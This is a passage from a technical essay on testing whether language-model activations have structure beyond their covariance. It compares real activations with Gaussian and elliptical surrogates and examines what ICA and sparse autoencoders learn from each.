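For $\sigma = 1$ and $\rho = 0.5$, this is $0.649/1.718 = 0.38$. For the lognormal variables to have a correlation of 0.5, the Gaussians need a correlation of 0.62. The lowest attainable correlation, with $\rho = -1$, is $-e^{-\sigma^2}$, or about −0.37 for $\sigma = 1$. This limit applies to every joint distribution of two such lognormal variables, because pairing the largest values of one with the smallest of the other gives the lowest possible correlation.

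| $\sigma$ | Correlation after remapping, from 0.5 | Gaussian correlation needed for 0.5 | Lowest attainable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.53 | −0.78 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.62 | −0.37 |
| 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.74 | −0.11 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.83 | −0.02 |

Massive activations are closer to the bottom row. Suppose two coordinates are each 1 on 1% of tokens and 0 on the rest. Remapping two Gaussians with a correlation of 0.5 to these values reduces their correlation to only about 0.12.

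Real coordinates cannot exceed these limits, since they have the values in question. The analyst could therefore correct the bias beforehand by finding, for each pair of coordinates, the Gaussian correlation that gives the right result after remapping. For 768 coordinates, this takes 294,528 easy calculations. Unlike the iteration, this method ensures that all dependence between coordinates comes from a Gaussian.

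But there may be no set of Gaussians that has all the corrected correlations at once. Suppose that on every token exactly one of three coordinates is 1 and the others are 0, and that each is 1 equally often. Every pair of coordinates then has a correlation of −0.5, and the two are never 1 on the same token. Two remapped Gaussians can match this only if their correlation before remapping is −1, and three variables cannot all have a correlation of −1 with each other.

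In this example, the iteration cannot give a useful surrogate either. The covariance implies that the sum of the three coordinates has zero variance, so the sum is 1 on every token. Since each coordinate is 0 or 1, exactly one is active on each token. Any surrogate with the exact values and the exact covariance is therefore a reshuffled copy of the data, and no test against it could detect that the three coordinates exclude one another.

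### The choice of axes

Remapping by rank also depends on the choice of axes. As the first section noted, it preserves heavy tails along individual coordinates, so the test cannot detect them, but it may not preserve tails along other directions.

For example, if the two sparse sources from the first section lie along the coordinate axes, the remapped surrogate has two independent coordinates with the same sparse values, so its distribution matches the original. If the data are rotated by 45°, each coordinate is a mixture of the two sources, and the surrogate loses most of the excess kurtosis in the source directions.

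| Data | Excess kurtosis along a source | Halfway between the sources |
|---|---|---|
| Real cloud | 7 | 3.5 |
| Gaussian surrogate | 0 | 0 |
| Remapped, coordinates along the sources | 7 | 3.5 |
| Remapped, coordinates halfway between | 1.75 | 3.5 |
| Elliptical surrogate | 5.25 | 5.25 |

Whether this matters depends on where the activations come from. After a ReLU, each coordinate is a neuron with its own threshold, and features may well line up with neurons. In the stream of activations between layers, there is less reason to expect this alignment, but massive activations occur in a few particular coordinates. If real activations differ from remapped surrogates, they have structure beyond the tails of individual coordinates, but if there is no difference, the features may be absent or may lie along the coordinates. One compromise is to remap only the few coordinates with massive activations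 and leave the others Gaussian.

### The elliptical surrogate

The elliptical surrogate does not favour any axes. For each token, compute the length of its whitened activation,

$$r_i = \left\lVert \Sigma^{-1/2}(x_i - \mu)\right\rVert,$$

then draw a random direction $u_i$, uniform over the unit sphere, and set

$$x_i' = \mu + r_i\,\Sigma^{1/2}u_i.$$

Giving each whitened activation a random direction keeps its length $r_i$ exactly. The covariance is right on average, because the mean of $r_i^2$ is $d$ and the covariance of a random direction is the identity divided by $d$. Rescaling to make the covariance exact changes the lengths slightly. Because each token keeps its own length, any relation between length and position also survives.

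For the two sparse sources, this surrogate keeps the 81% of points at the centre and spreads the rest evenly around two circles. Its excess kurtosis is 5.25 in every direction, which equals the real cloud's average over all directions. The surrogate therefore keeps the heavy tails but no longer shows the axes of the two sources.

In general, a surrogate of this kind has excess kurtosis

$$\kappa = \frac{3\,\mathbb{E}[r^4]}{d(d+2)} - 3$$

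along every direction. For $d$ independent sources with an excess kurtosis of 7, this equals $21/(d+2)$, which is 5.25 for two sources but only 0.027 for 768. With many coordinates, the elliptical surrogate therefore retains almost none of the tails that come from separate sparse features, so it weakens a test for such features far less than remapping along the right axes would. What it does retain is variation in the scale of whole tokens, which can be enough on its own to make a test reject the Gaussian null.

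For the same reason, this surrogate does not reproduce massive activations. The two-valued coefficient from the beginning of this section is 8.4 standard deviations above its mean on 1.4% of tokens. If the other 767 whitened directions are Gaussian, a massive token's whitened length is about 28.9, compared with 27.7 for an ordinary token. The surrogate randomizes each token's direction, which spreads that small difference over all 768 dimensions. Its excess kurtosis along the first component is about 0.0003, instead of 66.

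#### Setting the massive part aside

Bypass suggests a way around this, which is to keep every token's real coefficient along the first principal component and replace only the rest of the vector with a Gaussian or elliptical surrogate. These coefficients are uncorrelated with the rest of the vector, so drawing the rest independently preserves the full covariance on average. The massive activations along that component then stay on the same tokens at the same size.

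The independence assumption is weak because massive tokens may also be unusual in other directions. In Delisle and Tan's GPT-2 experiments, the squared error outside the first component under bypass averaged 106 on large-norm tokens and 565 on ordinary ones, which suggests that the rest of the vector differs between the two groups. Fitting a separate covariance to the massive tokens would address this, but they make up only 1.4% of a million tokens, or about 18 tokens per coordinate, far fewer than the 420 needed for 10% accuracy.

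A simpler method is to copy the massive tokens into the surrogate unchanged and fit the Gaussian to the others. The test then doesn't cover the copied tokens, but an SAE trained on either dataset has to represent the same massive activations, so they should no longer dominate the comparison.

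## What does independent component analysis return when the data are Gaussian?

ICA has no unique solution on a Gaussian surrogate, because every rotation of the whitened data fits equally well. The algorithm still returns a full set of components, and in a finite sample some of them can look clearly non-Gaussian. Anyone who claims that ICA has found features in a language model needs to know how large this effect is.

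### Why at most one source may be Gaussian

As the first section explained, the density of a whitened Gaussian vector $z$ depends only on its length. ICA outputs $y = Uz$ for some orthogonal matrix $U$. Since $U$ leaves lengths unchanged, $y$ has the same density as $z$ whatever $U$ is. The outputs are always $d$ independent standard normal variables, so every $U$ satisfies ICA's assumption that the sources are independent, and more data cannot help choose between them.

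Comon proved in 1994 that the sources are identifiable, up to their order, sign and scale, only if at most one of them is Gaussian. Roussos (2018), in *Data Decomposition*, traces this result to the Darmois–Skitovich theorem. By that theorem, if two weighted sums of the same independent variables have no zero weights and are independent of each other, all the variables must be Gaussian.

Suppose we rotate two independent sources by 30°. Each output then contains both sources, so the outputs can be independent only if both sources are Gaussian. If either source is non-Gaussian, the outputs are dependent, and ICA can in principle detect that the rotation is wrong. A single Gaussian source therefore doesn't prevent ICA from separating the sources.

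When several sources are Gaussian, ICA can still recover the non-Gaussian ones, but it returns the Gaussian ones as arbitrary mixtures of each other (Hyvärinen, Karhunen and Oja, *Independent Component Analysis*, 2001). Activations could well consist of some sparse features and a remainder close to Gaussian. ICA would then return some real components and some arbitrary ones, and its output would not show which are which.

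### Spurious components in a finite sample

All this concerns the distribution itself. A finite sample from a Gaussian is never perfectly round, and ICA will find whatever irregularities it has.

The simplest irregularity is a single token. Let $z_1, \dots, z_n$ be a whitened Gaussian sample, and let $w = z_1/\|z_1\|$ be the direction that points at the first token. That token's coordinate along $w$ is its full length, which is close to $\sqrt{d}$, or 27.7 for $d = 768$. The other tokens have nothing to do with $w$, so their coordinates are close to standard normal, with an average fourth power of 3. The average over the whole sample is therefore

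$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\|z_1\|^4 + \sum_{i=2}^{n}(w\cdot z_i)^4\right) \approx \frac{d^2}{n} + 3,$$

and subtracting 3 gives an excess kurtosis of about $d^2/n$.

| Tokens | $d = 768$ | $d = 2{,}304$ | Standard deviation along a fixed direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 5.9 | 53 | 0.015 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.59 | 5.3 | 0.005 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.06 | 0.53 | 0.0015 |

The last column is $\sqrt{24/n}$, the sampling error of the kurtosis along a direction chosen without looking at the data. With 768 coordinates and a million tokens, the kurtosis along a direction $w$ that points at one token is 120 times this error, even though the data are exactly Gaussian. On fresh tokens from the same Gaussian, the kurtosis along $w$ would be near zero.

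A search can find a higher excess kurtosis than an arbitrary token gives. The longest of a million whitened tokens has a squared length of about 970 instead of 768, which raises the excess kurtosis from 0.59 to about 0.9. The effect isn't limited to one component, because random tokens are nearly perpendicular to each other. Random matrix theory implies that one can turn 768 of them into a full set of perpendicular directions, each with a cosine of about 0.85 to its own token. All 768 components would then have an excess kurtosis of about 0.3 at a million tokens and 3 at a hundred thousand.

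These directions also tend to hold the algorithm once it reaches them. FastICA, the most popular ICA algorithm, starts from a random unit vector and updates it repeatedly. In the version based on kurtosis, the update is

$$w \;\leftarrow\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_i z_i\,(w\cdot z_i)^3 - 3w,$$

after which the algorithm rescales $w$ to length one. If $w$ points at a token, the right-hand side is $(d^2/n)\,w$ plus a random vector of length about $\sqrt{6d/n}$. For 768 coordinates and a million tokens, these have lengths of 0.59 and 0.07, so the update turns $w$ by only about 7°.

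ICA users call this overlearning. Särelä and Vigário (2003), in *Overlearning in Marginal Distribution-Based ICA*, warn that ICA produces spike-like signals if there are too few samples or too much noise. They also describe a second kind of overlearning, which affects signals with most of their power at low frequencies and produces false bumps instead of spikes. They demonstrate both kinds on artificial signals and magnetic recordings of the brain. The same risk applies to projection pursuit, an older method that Roussos describes as a search for the least Gaussian directions in a dataset.

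Text can produce a counterpart to bumps. Suppose a sample has 100 tokens from each of 10,000 documents, and whitened activations from the same document have a correlation of $\rho$ in every coordinate. Pointing $w$ at what one document's activations have in common gives an excess kurtosis of about $100\rho^2 d^2/n$. For $d = 768$ and $\rho = 0.2$, this is 2.4, four times the value from pointing $w$ at a single token. The component would be active throughout one document and could easily be mistaken for a topic.

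#### Less sensitive measures

Hyvärinen and colleagues warn that kurtosis can depend mostly on a few observations far from the centre. They recommend averaging $\log\cosh(w \cdot z)$, which grows only linearly for large values, as a general-purpose alternative. For 768 coordinates and a million tokens, pointing $w$ at one token changes this average by less than three times its sampling error, whereas it changes kurtosis by 120 times its sampling error.

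ICA with the log-cosh measure should therefore return fewer single-token spikes on Gaussian data. It still searches a 768-dimensional space for the largest chance deviation, which will usually involve many tokens. So $d^2/n$ shows how much kurtosis can be found in a Gaussian sample, but it doesn't predict what a log-cosh fit would return.

### How much data does FastICA need?

Spurious directions would matter less if ICA always found the real ones first. Ricci, Bardone and Goldt (2025), in *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs*, studied how many samples ICA needs to find a real direction when only one direction is non-Gaussian. In their artificial data, each sample is white Gaussian noise plus a hidden direction $v$ multiplied by a randomly chosen positive or negative constant. They whiten the data so that the covariance contains no information about $v$.

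The table combines their results with earlier ones that they summarise. The thresholds show how the required number of samples grows with $d$ but omit constants and logarithmic factors, so the last column gives only a rough idea of scale. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard way to train neural networks, here uses one new sample per step.

| Method | Samples needed | For $d = 768$ |
|---|---|---|
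| Any method, with unlimited computing | $d$ | 768 |
| Any efficient method | $d^2$ | 590,000 |
| SGD with a smoothed kurtosis objective | $d^2$ | 590,000 |
| Ordinary SGD | $d^3$ | 450 million |
| FastICA | $d^4$ | 350 billion |

With about $d^4$ samples, FastICA's first step from a random start finds $v$ almost perfectly. With fewer than $d^3$, it ends about as far from $v$ as it began. Between $d^3$ and $d^4$, it makes some progress, but less as $d$ grows. Simulations matched these results. With $d^2$ samples FastICA never left its starting region, with $d^{3.2}$ it made slow and erratic progress, and with $d^4$ it found $v$ within a few steps.

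The fourth power comes from the update formula. If $\kappa$ is the excess kurtosis along $v$ and $\alpha$ is the cosine between $w$ and $v$, the update is $\kappa\alpha^3 v$ plus noise of length proportional to $\sqrt{d/n}$. For a random start, $\alpha$ is about $1/\sqrt{d}$, so the first term has length about $|\kappa|/d^{3/2}$. It exceeds the noise only if $n$ is larger than roughly $d^4/\kappa^2$.

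Rattray and Basalyga found a similar result in an older paper, *Scaling laws and local minima in Hebbian ICA*. They also looked for one non-Gaussian component in a high-dimensional Gaussian background, but with a different learning rule, and needed surprisingly many examples to avoid getting stuck near the starting point.

Real data can be much easier for FastICA. Ricci and colleagues ran it on patches from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. With $2d$ patches it made no progress, but with $2d^2$ it found a non-Gaussian direction from the start, far sooner than the theory predicts. They measured progress on test patches, so a direction that only pointed at one training patch would show none. They attribute the result to images being strongly non-Gaussian, though their estimates of how strongly were still changing with patch size.

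The formula supports this explanation, because the required sample size is proportional to $1/\kappa^2$. Many non-Gaussian directions should also help, because a random start will be closer to some than to others. Among 768 perpendicular directions, the closest typically has a cosine of about 0.12 with the start, compared with 0.036 for a single direction, which makes $\alpha^3$ more than 30 times larger. Ricci and colleagues leave the case of several directions to future work.

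### ICA on language-model activations

Liu and Han (2026), in *ICA Lens*, applied FastICA to GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base. They fitted it separately to the token embeddings and to the activations after each layer. For each layer they used one million activations from random positions in Pile-10k, a public text collection. That is $1.7d^2$ samples for GPT-2, close to the sample size that worked for images, but only $0.19d^2$ for Gemma, whose activations have 2,304 coordinates.

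Standard FastICA often failed to converge. Liu and Han mainly dealt with this by scaling every activation to length one before centring and whitening, which limits the influence of massive activations. With a million GPT-2 activations, this raised the number of layers that converged from 2 to 8 out of 12. They also accepted a fit if 95% of its components had stabilised, which added two layers. If a layer still failed, they halved the number of components and tried again.

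Convergence alone is weak evidence that the components are real. FastICA converged in 9 GPT-2 layers when run on only 1,000 scaled activations, and in 8 when run on a million. With only 1,000 tokens, about 77% of the variance along a direction pointed at one token comes from that token.

#### Kurtosis of three kinds of direction

Liu and Han then measured the excess kurtosis of the scaled activations along three sets of directions: 32,768 random directions per layer, the decoder directions of public SAEs, and the ICA components. Activations along the random directions were close to Gaussian in all three models. They were more heavy-tailed along the SAE decoder directions, although SAE training does not maximise kurtosis, and most heavy-tailed along the ICA components.

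Among the GPT-2 components described in detail, one that responds to the word "after" has a kurtosis of 298, one that responds to scientific citations has a kurtosis of 33, and one that responds to the language of video games has a kurtosis of 31.

#### What people made of the components

To test whether the components are interpretable, Liu and Han drew 50 converged components at random from each model. Expert annotators read the text where each component was strongest, proposed a label, and wrote new sentences that should or should not activate it. The video-game component, for instance, scored 21.5 on a sentence of tactical advice about fighting a dragon and 0.2 on a sentence with the same grammar about leaving before dinner.

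| Confidence in the label | GPT-2 Small | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 3.5 2B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 44 | 43 | 40 | 127 |
| Medium | 4 | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| Low | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| Unclear | 1 | 2 | 5 | 8 |

A second expert tested the 127 high-confidence labels with new pairs of sentences and found 121 supported and 6 partly supported. The labels most often concerned a single word (54 components), followed by short phrases (33) and sentence-level patterns (20). Others concerned spelling, position, genre or repetition.

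The tests on new sentences are good evidence that these components don't just reflect chance patterns in the million tokens. But the annotators labelled only ICA components, so the audit can't show whether ICA was needed to find them, or how much more interpretable they are than directions chosen in a simpler way. For example, a direction pointed at one real activation of "after" would probably respond to other uses of "after" too.

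Liu and Han also compared ICA with other methods on SAEBench, a set of tests for SAEs. One test picks the few components that best separate two classes of text and trains a classifier on them alone. ICA was competitive with public SAEs on this test and consistently better than principal component analysis. Since principal components depend only on the covariance, the result suggests that higher-order structure helps. But principal components are only one of many sets of directions consistent with the covariance, so comparing against ICA fitted to a Gaussian surrogate would be more direct.

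#### Kurtosis and short context

Liu and Han measured how much preceding text each component needs. They took the tokens where the component's score had the same sign as its maximum and was at least half as large, and ran the model on only the last few tokens up to that point. The component's context length is the length of the shortest excerpt, up to 11 tokens, for which it is again among the 15 strongest components with the right sign, averaged over examples.

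Components with higher kurtosis needed less context, with rank correlations between −0.41 and −0.50 in the three models. Liu and Han suggest that this explains an earlier finding that SAE features with higher kurtosis receive better auto-interpretability scores. A component that responds to one word is easier to explain from a few examples than one that depends on a whole paragraph.

Rarity may explain part of the link. A binary feature that is on for a fraction $p$ of tokens has an excess kurtosis of $1/(p(1-p)) - 6$. This is about 295 if the feature is on for one token in 300, but about 28 if it is on for 3% of tokens. Specific words are usually rarer than grammatical patterns or topics, so ranking components by kurtosis will tend to put word detectors first.

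### Random directions and a refitted control

Random directions are a weak baseline because ICA chooses its directions to be non-Gaussian. In a Gaussian sample of a million tokens with 768 coordinates each, the highest excess kurtosis among 32,768 random directions would be only about 0.02, whereas a direction pointing at a single token would have an excess kurtosis of 0.59. ICA could therefore easily beat the random baseline on data with no higher-order structure.

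Random directions can look Gaussian even when the data are highly structured. With the 768 sparse sources from the previous section, a random direction after whitening has an excess kurtosis of only about 0.03. Liu and Han's random directions also differ from ICA's in second-order statistics, because they were drawn in the original coordinates, where every projection mostly reflects the few directions with the largest variance, while ICA works on whitened data.

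Refitting ICA to a surrogate removes both problems. The analyst makes a Gaussian surrogate of the scaled activations, applies the same scaling, whitening and log-cosh fit to it, and compares the kurtosis of the resulting components with that of the components fitted to the real activations. None of the three sets of directions in Liu and Han's comparison comes from such a fit, and it is unclear whether anyone else has tried it on language-model activations.

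For GPT-2, $d^2/n$ is 0.59, which is about the kurtosis that one token of a Gaussian sample can produce. The observed kurtoses of 31, 33 and 298 are about 50 to 500 times larger, so a Gaussian surrogate almost certainly would not reproduce them. For Gemma, $d^2/n$ is 5.3, so a Gaussian sample of the same size contains a direction with a kurtosis of 5, even though a component with that kurtosis would stand out among random directions.

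An elliptical surrogate, which keeps the whitened length $r_i$ of every token, is a harder test. A component pointing at token $i$ then has an excess kurtosis of about $r_i^4/n$. With a million tokens, a length of 75 gives a kurtosis of 31, and a length of 131 gives 298. These lengths are 2.7 and 4.7 times the typical length for 768 coordinates. A few unusually long tokens could therefore produce kurtoses like those in GPT-2 even if their directions were random. Scaling each activation to length one doesn't prevent this, because whitening changes the lengths again.

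The number of high-scoring tokens per component is a further check. Liu and Han typically found about 20 tokens that scored at least half the component's maximum. In a Gaussian or elliptical surrogate, a direction pointed at one token would usually have just that one. A component with nearly normal scores would have about 7,000 in a million, because its maximum would be only about five standard deviations. If Liu and Han counted over the whole sample, 20 fits neither pattern and is what one would expect from a rare feature that recurs in different texts or from a passage repeated in the collection.

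## What does a sparse autoencoder learn when the data are Gaussian?

ICA on a Gaussian surrogate returns an arbitrary rotation. An SAE's directions are also arbitrary to some extent, but the SAE still lowers its reconstruction error a lot, even though the data contain no sparse sources. It can do this because it chooses latents separately for each token, and even pure noise has some coordinates that happen to be large on a given token.

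### Reconstructing noise from a few coordinates

Take a vector of $d$ independent standard normal coordinates. Keeping a fixed 10% of them and setting the rest to zero keeps 10% of the variance. Suppose we instead keep the 10% with the largest absolute values, chosen afresh for each vector. With many coordinates, this amounts to keeping every coordinate whose absolute value exceeds $t = 1.645$, since a standard normal variable does so 10% of the time. The share of the variance kept is

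$$\mathbb{E}\left[z^2;\ |z|>t\right] = 2t\,\varphi(t) + P(|z|>t) = 0.339 + 0.100 = 0.439,$$

where $\varphi$ is the normal density. So choosing the coordinates vector by vector keeps about 44% of the variance.

An SAE's latents cannot be negative, so it can do the same with two latents per coordinate, one for positive values and one for negative values. For 768 coordinates, that is 1,536 latents, with 77 active on each token.

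For comparison, if the data come from 768 independent sparse sources like those in the first section, each zero 90% of the time, about 77 sources are nonzero on a typical token. 77 active latents along the source directions then keep about 96% of the variance. Along randomly rotated axes, every coordinate is close to Gaussian, and the share is only about 44%. For the Gaussian surrogate of these data, the share is 44% along any axes.

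#### Uneven variances

Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, which makes them easier to compress. The table gives the share of the variance kept by 77 of 768 independent Gaussian coordinates, for three sets of variances.

| Variances of the coordinates | Best fixed 10% | Largest 10% on each token |
|---|---|---|
| All equal | 10% | 44% |
| A tenth of them nine times the rest | 50% | 61% |
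| Inversely proportional to rank | 68% | 78% |

In the last row, the nth coordinate has 1/n of the variance of the first. The explained variance is 78% without any higher-order structure, and principal component analysis, which gives the best fixed set, reaches 68%. If an SAE explains 80% of the variance of real activations, nearly all of that could therefore come from the covariance.

#### More latents

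An SAE can also have many more than two latents per coordinate, but on noise with equal variances, adding latents reduces the reconstruction error only slowly. If $k$ latents are active at once, doubling the dictionary gives about $2^k$ times as many combinations. Each combination reconstructs well only the vectors near its own $k$-dimensional subspace, and in high dimensions very few vectors are near any one such subspace. For 768 coordinates and $k = 32$, this counting argument suggests that doubling a large dictionary lowers the best possible error by less than 10%.

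Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, report that error falls much more slowly with dictionary size on synthetic Gaussian data than on GPT-2 activations. They suggest that the error on real activations may level off because part of the activations is unstructured. The rate at which error falls could therefore distinguish real activations from Gaussian surrogates better than the error of a single SAE.

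### What should carry over to a surrogate?

The calculations above imply that much of the explained variance should carry over to Gaussian data. Whether the sparsity also carries over depends on the kind of SAE. A TopK SAE has at most $k$ active latents for each input, whatever the data, because its designer chose $k$. An SAE that penalizes the size of its activations has no such limit, so the number of active latents depends on the data.

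The preference for high-variance directions should carry over too. Suppose the latents lie along perpendicular directions, and the loss is the squared error divided by $d$ plus $\lambda$ times the sum of the activations. If a token's coordinate along one direction is $x$, the best activation for the matching latent is

$$a = \max\left(0,\ |x| - \tfrac{\lambda d}{2}\right).$$

With $\lambda = 0.001$ and $d = 768$, the threshold is 0.384. On Gaussian data, the projection onto a direction with a standard deviation of 1 exceeds this threshold in magnitude on 70% of tokens, but with a standard deviation of 0.1 it does so on only about 0.01%. The covariance alone is therefore enough to make the SAE almost ignore low-variance directions.

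On Gaussian surrogate data, latents should no longer switch clearly between on and off. For any encoder direction $w$, the product $w \cdot x$ is exactly normal on fresh surrogate tokens, however the SAE was trained. If a ReLU latent is active on 1% of these tokens, its average value when active is 0.34 standard deviations of $w \cdot x$, and it exceeds one standard deviation on 4% of its active tokens. Its most common active values are barely above zero, with no gap between "on" and "off". By contrast, the sparse source in the first section is either exactly zero or more than three standard deviations from zero.

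Seed stability should also fall sharply, at least if all directions have equal variance. In that case, rotating all the encoder and decoder directions together does not change the expected loss, so the data do not determine which rotation of a dictionary the SAE learns. Adam, which is commonly used to train SAEs, might still make some rotations slightly more likely than others, because it rescales each parameter's update separately and so treats the coordinate axes differently from other directions.

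This argument is weaker when the variances are uneven. Autoencoders trained from different seeds may learn the same few high-variance directions, and two latents can look alike just because both are partly aligned with the same one. If two decoder directions each have a cosine of 0.85 with the first principal component and are otherwise unrelated, their cosine with each other is about 0.72. The seed stability of a surrogate therefore has to be measured rather than assumed to be zero.

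### SAEs trained on covariance-matched surrogates

In an early forum comment on SAEs, a reader asked for tests on data that do not contain many features. Li ran the closest experiment on network activations, using vision encoders rather than language models.

Li trained ReLU SAEs with the penalty described above on real tokens and on their Gaussian surrogates. Two of the settings were layer 11 of SigLIP, with 6,144 latents per SAE, and layer 11 of DINOv2, with 3,072. Both encoders have 12 layers. As a further control, Li trained SAEs on real tokens with the decoder directions frozen at their random starting values. There were five SAEs of each kind.

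| SAE | Variance unexplained | Active latents per token | Matched pairs that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP, real tokens | 9.6% | 223 | 1,057 of 2,560 |
| SigLIP, Gaussian surrogate | 10.6% | 819 | 0 of 2,560 |
| SigLIP, random decoder | 14.0% | 929 | 0 of 3,200 |
| DINOv2, real tokens | 4.5% | 76 | 1,790 of 2,560 |
| DINOv2, Gaussian surrogate | 7.4% | 376 | 1 of 2,560 |
| DINOv2, random decoder | 10.7% | 389 | 0 of 3,200 |

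The second column agrees with the prediction about explained variance. For SigLIP, the SAEs explain 90.4% of the variance in real tokens and 89.4% in Gaussian ones. From these two numbers alone, a reader might conclude that higher-order structure hardly matters.

The third column shows, however, that the surrogate SAEs need nearly four times as many active latents for SigLIP and five times as many for DINOv2. For SigLIP, the SAE represents each token with 819 active latents, more than the token's 768 coordinates. An exact solution to the same penalised problem would never need more than 768, so some of the excess comes from the encoder, which must select the latents in one linear step.

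These results also show why explained variance and sparsity have to be compared together. With a fixed penalty, the loss of higher-order structure appeared mostly as extra active latents. Li did not test a TopK SAE, where the loss would have to appear as reconstruction error instead.

The SAEs in each setting shared a single Gaussian dataset, which limits the comparison as a statistical test. By the rank formula in the first section, one surrogate cannot give a p-value below 1/2, however many SAEs are trained on it. Still, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The five SAEs had 221 to 225 active latents on real SigLIP tokens and 817 to 822 on Gaussian ones, and with about a million tokens, another Gaussian draw should give much the same result.

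#### Matching latents by their effects

The last column of the table shows whether matched latents have similar effects on the encoder's output. Li sampled 128 latents from each SAE trained on real tokens and matched each one to a latent in other SAEs by decoder direction. For each pair, Li removed one latent's contribution from every token, ran the remaining layers, and recorded how the encoder's output changed, then did the same with the matched latent. The pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change.

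When both SAEs were trained on real tokens, 41% of latent pairs passed for SigLIP and 70% for DINOv2. When the second SAE was trained on Gaussian tokens, only one pair passed across both settings. So covariance alone is not enough for an SAE to learn latents with the same effects as those learned from real tokens.

However, the test is too strict to measure partial resemblance. In another control, Li shuffled the matches between SAEs trained on real tokens, and none of the 4,608 resulting pairs passed. A surrogate SAE's latents could have much in common with the real ones, such as favoring the same high-variance directions, and still fail the test.

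The experiment also does not measure seed stability on Gaussian data. That would require matching the SAEs trained on surrogates with each other, and Li reports only matches from SAEs trained on real tokens to SAEs trained on surrogates.

Li also did not train surrogate SAEs at DINOv2's layer 6, where the comparison would have been especially informative. SAEs trained on real tokens had 552 active latents there, and only 12% of their matched pairs passed. Without a surrogate, we cannot tell how much those SAEs differ from what the covariance alone would produce.

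### How stable are real latents across seeds?

The latents of an SAE have no natural order, so comparing two SAEs first requires deciding which latents correspond. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, use the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one matching with the highest total similarity. They run it once on encoder directions and once on decoder directions. A latent counts as shared only if both matchings give it the same partner and its encoder and decoder cosine similarities with that partner are both at least 0.7.

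"Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features" reports on TopK SAEs with about 33,000 latents, trained on the output of the sixth feed-forward layer of Pythia-160M. The SAEs saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. Two of them shared 42% of their latents. Two SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Across nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of latents appeared in only one SAE.

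Chance matches between unrelated directions cannot explain figures this high, because among 33,000 random directions in 768 dimensions, the closest to a given direction typically has a cosine of about 0.15 with it. But as in the ICA comparison, random directions do not reflect the covariance of the activations. A covariance-matched surrogate might give a stability of 2% or 20%, and only the difference between that value and 42% would be evidence of higher-order structure.

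#### What changes the stability

Paulo and Belrose found that separately trained SAEs have a larger share of latents in common when they are trained for longer, and a smaller share when they have larger dictionaries or more active latents. ReLU SAEs with a penalty on activation size were more stable than TopK SAEs. Delisle and Tan's example of two latents that together reconstruct one direction may partly explain this difference, since such a penalty increases the loss for that solution.

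The autoencoder trained on the surrogate must therefore have the same architecture, dictionary size, number of active latents and length of training as the one trained on the real data. Otherwise a difference in stability could come from the settings. Even with the same settings, autoencoders with a sparsity penalty could have very different numbers of active latents on the two datasets, as they did in Li's experiment. Comparing them at the same penalty is then separate from comparing them at the same sparsity.

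A latent can be interpretable even if it is unstable across seeds. One latent that responded to formal and legal wording had a cosine of 0.27 with its counterpart, but its description scored 0.91 out of 1. One SAE may find a real property of the data that an SAE trained from another seed misses or divides up differently. In general, though, latents shared by more seeds had higher auto-interpretability scores.

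#### Directions are only part of the match

Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* that, even with perfect reconstruction, two latents can have identical decoder directions and never be active together, or perpendicular directions and always be active in proportion to each other. Li's results show that this matters in practice. At layer 6 of DINOv2, 208 of the 512 pairs with encoder and decoder cosines above 0.7 failed the test based on their effects.

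Suvorikova and colleagues compare two SAEs using optimal transport instead of one-to-one matching. Each latent gets a weight proportional to its average squared activation, or energy, and one SAE's weights are redistributed over the other's latents so that the total distance moved, scaled by weight, is as small as possible. Two latents are close if they are active on the same tokens in similar proportions. One latent's weight can be divided among several, which suits cases where another seed splits that latent into parts.

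They applied this to SAEs of two sizes on GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and TinyStories-33M, a model trained on simple stories. The strongest latents, which held about half the energy, accounted for 16% to 29% of the disagreement between seeds. The weakest latents, which held about a tenth of the energy, accounted for 28% to 40%.

One possible explanation is that strong latents follow structure in the data, while weak ones divide up a nearly Gaussian remainder that has no preferred directions. But different ways of splitting genuine features would also produce this pattern. Running the same analysis on a covariance-matched surrogate could help distinguish these explanations, because the surrogate has no genuine features to split.

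### Gaussian controls for toy data and word vectors

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) mainly compared trained transformers with random-weight ones in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, but they also trained SAEs directly on Gaussian data. For each dataset, they varied the sparsity penalty from 0.001 to 100 and plotted explained variance against a measure of sparsity. The best trade-offs form a Pareto frontier. Sweeping the penalty avoids the difficulty with Li's numbers, where explained variance and sparsity changed at once.

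Their toy data had 512 features in 256 dimensions, with about five active at a time. At the same explained variance, SAEs trained on these data were much sparser than those trained on a Gaussian control. The gap was smaller for GloVe, a set of 400,000 word vectors from 2014. They also list the token embeddings of Pythia models as a dataset, but they plot frontiers only for the toy data and GloVe.

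The Gaussian controls had the same mean and variance as the data, but Heap and colleagues do not say that they matched the covariances between coordinates. This could matter even for the toy data. Random matrix theory implies that if 512 random directions in 256 dimensions were equally strong and independently active, the largest variance along any direction in the space would be about 34 times the smallest. A control with the same variance in every direction lacks this unevenness and is harder to compress for that reason alone.

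Some of the gap could therefore be due to the covariance. The gap for GloVe was already the smaller of the two, so higher-order structure may contribute only modestly to it. The GloVe result also comes from a single random seed, whereas the toy experiment used ten.

In a second step, Heap and colleagues passed all the datasets through a small two-layer network with random weights and trained SAEs on its outputs. The outputs of the Gaussian control were easier to reconstruct sparsely than its inputs, and the difference between the toy data and the control nearly vanished. A ReLU turns Gaussian inputs into non-Gaussian outputs, so the network adds higher-order structure. A Gaussian surrogate therefore has to replace the activations the SAE is trained on, not the inputs of an earlier layer.

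### Whitening as the reverse operation

Whitening does the opposite of a Gaussian surrogate. It removes correlations and differences in variance but preserves all the higher-order structure, because it is invertible.

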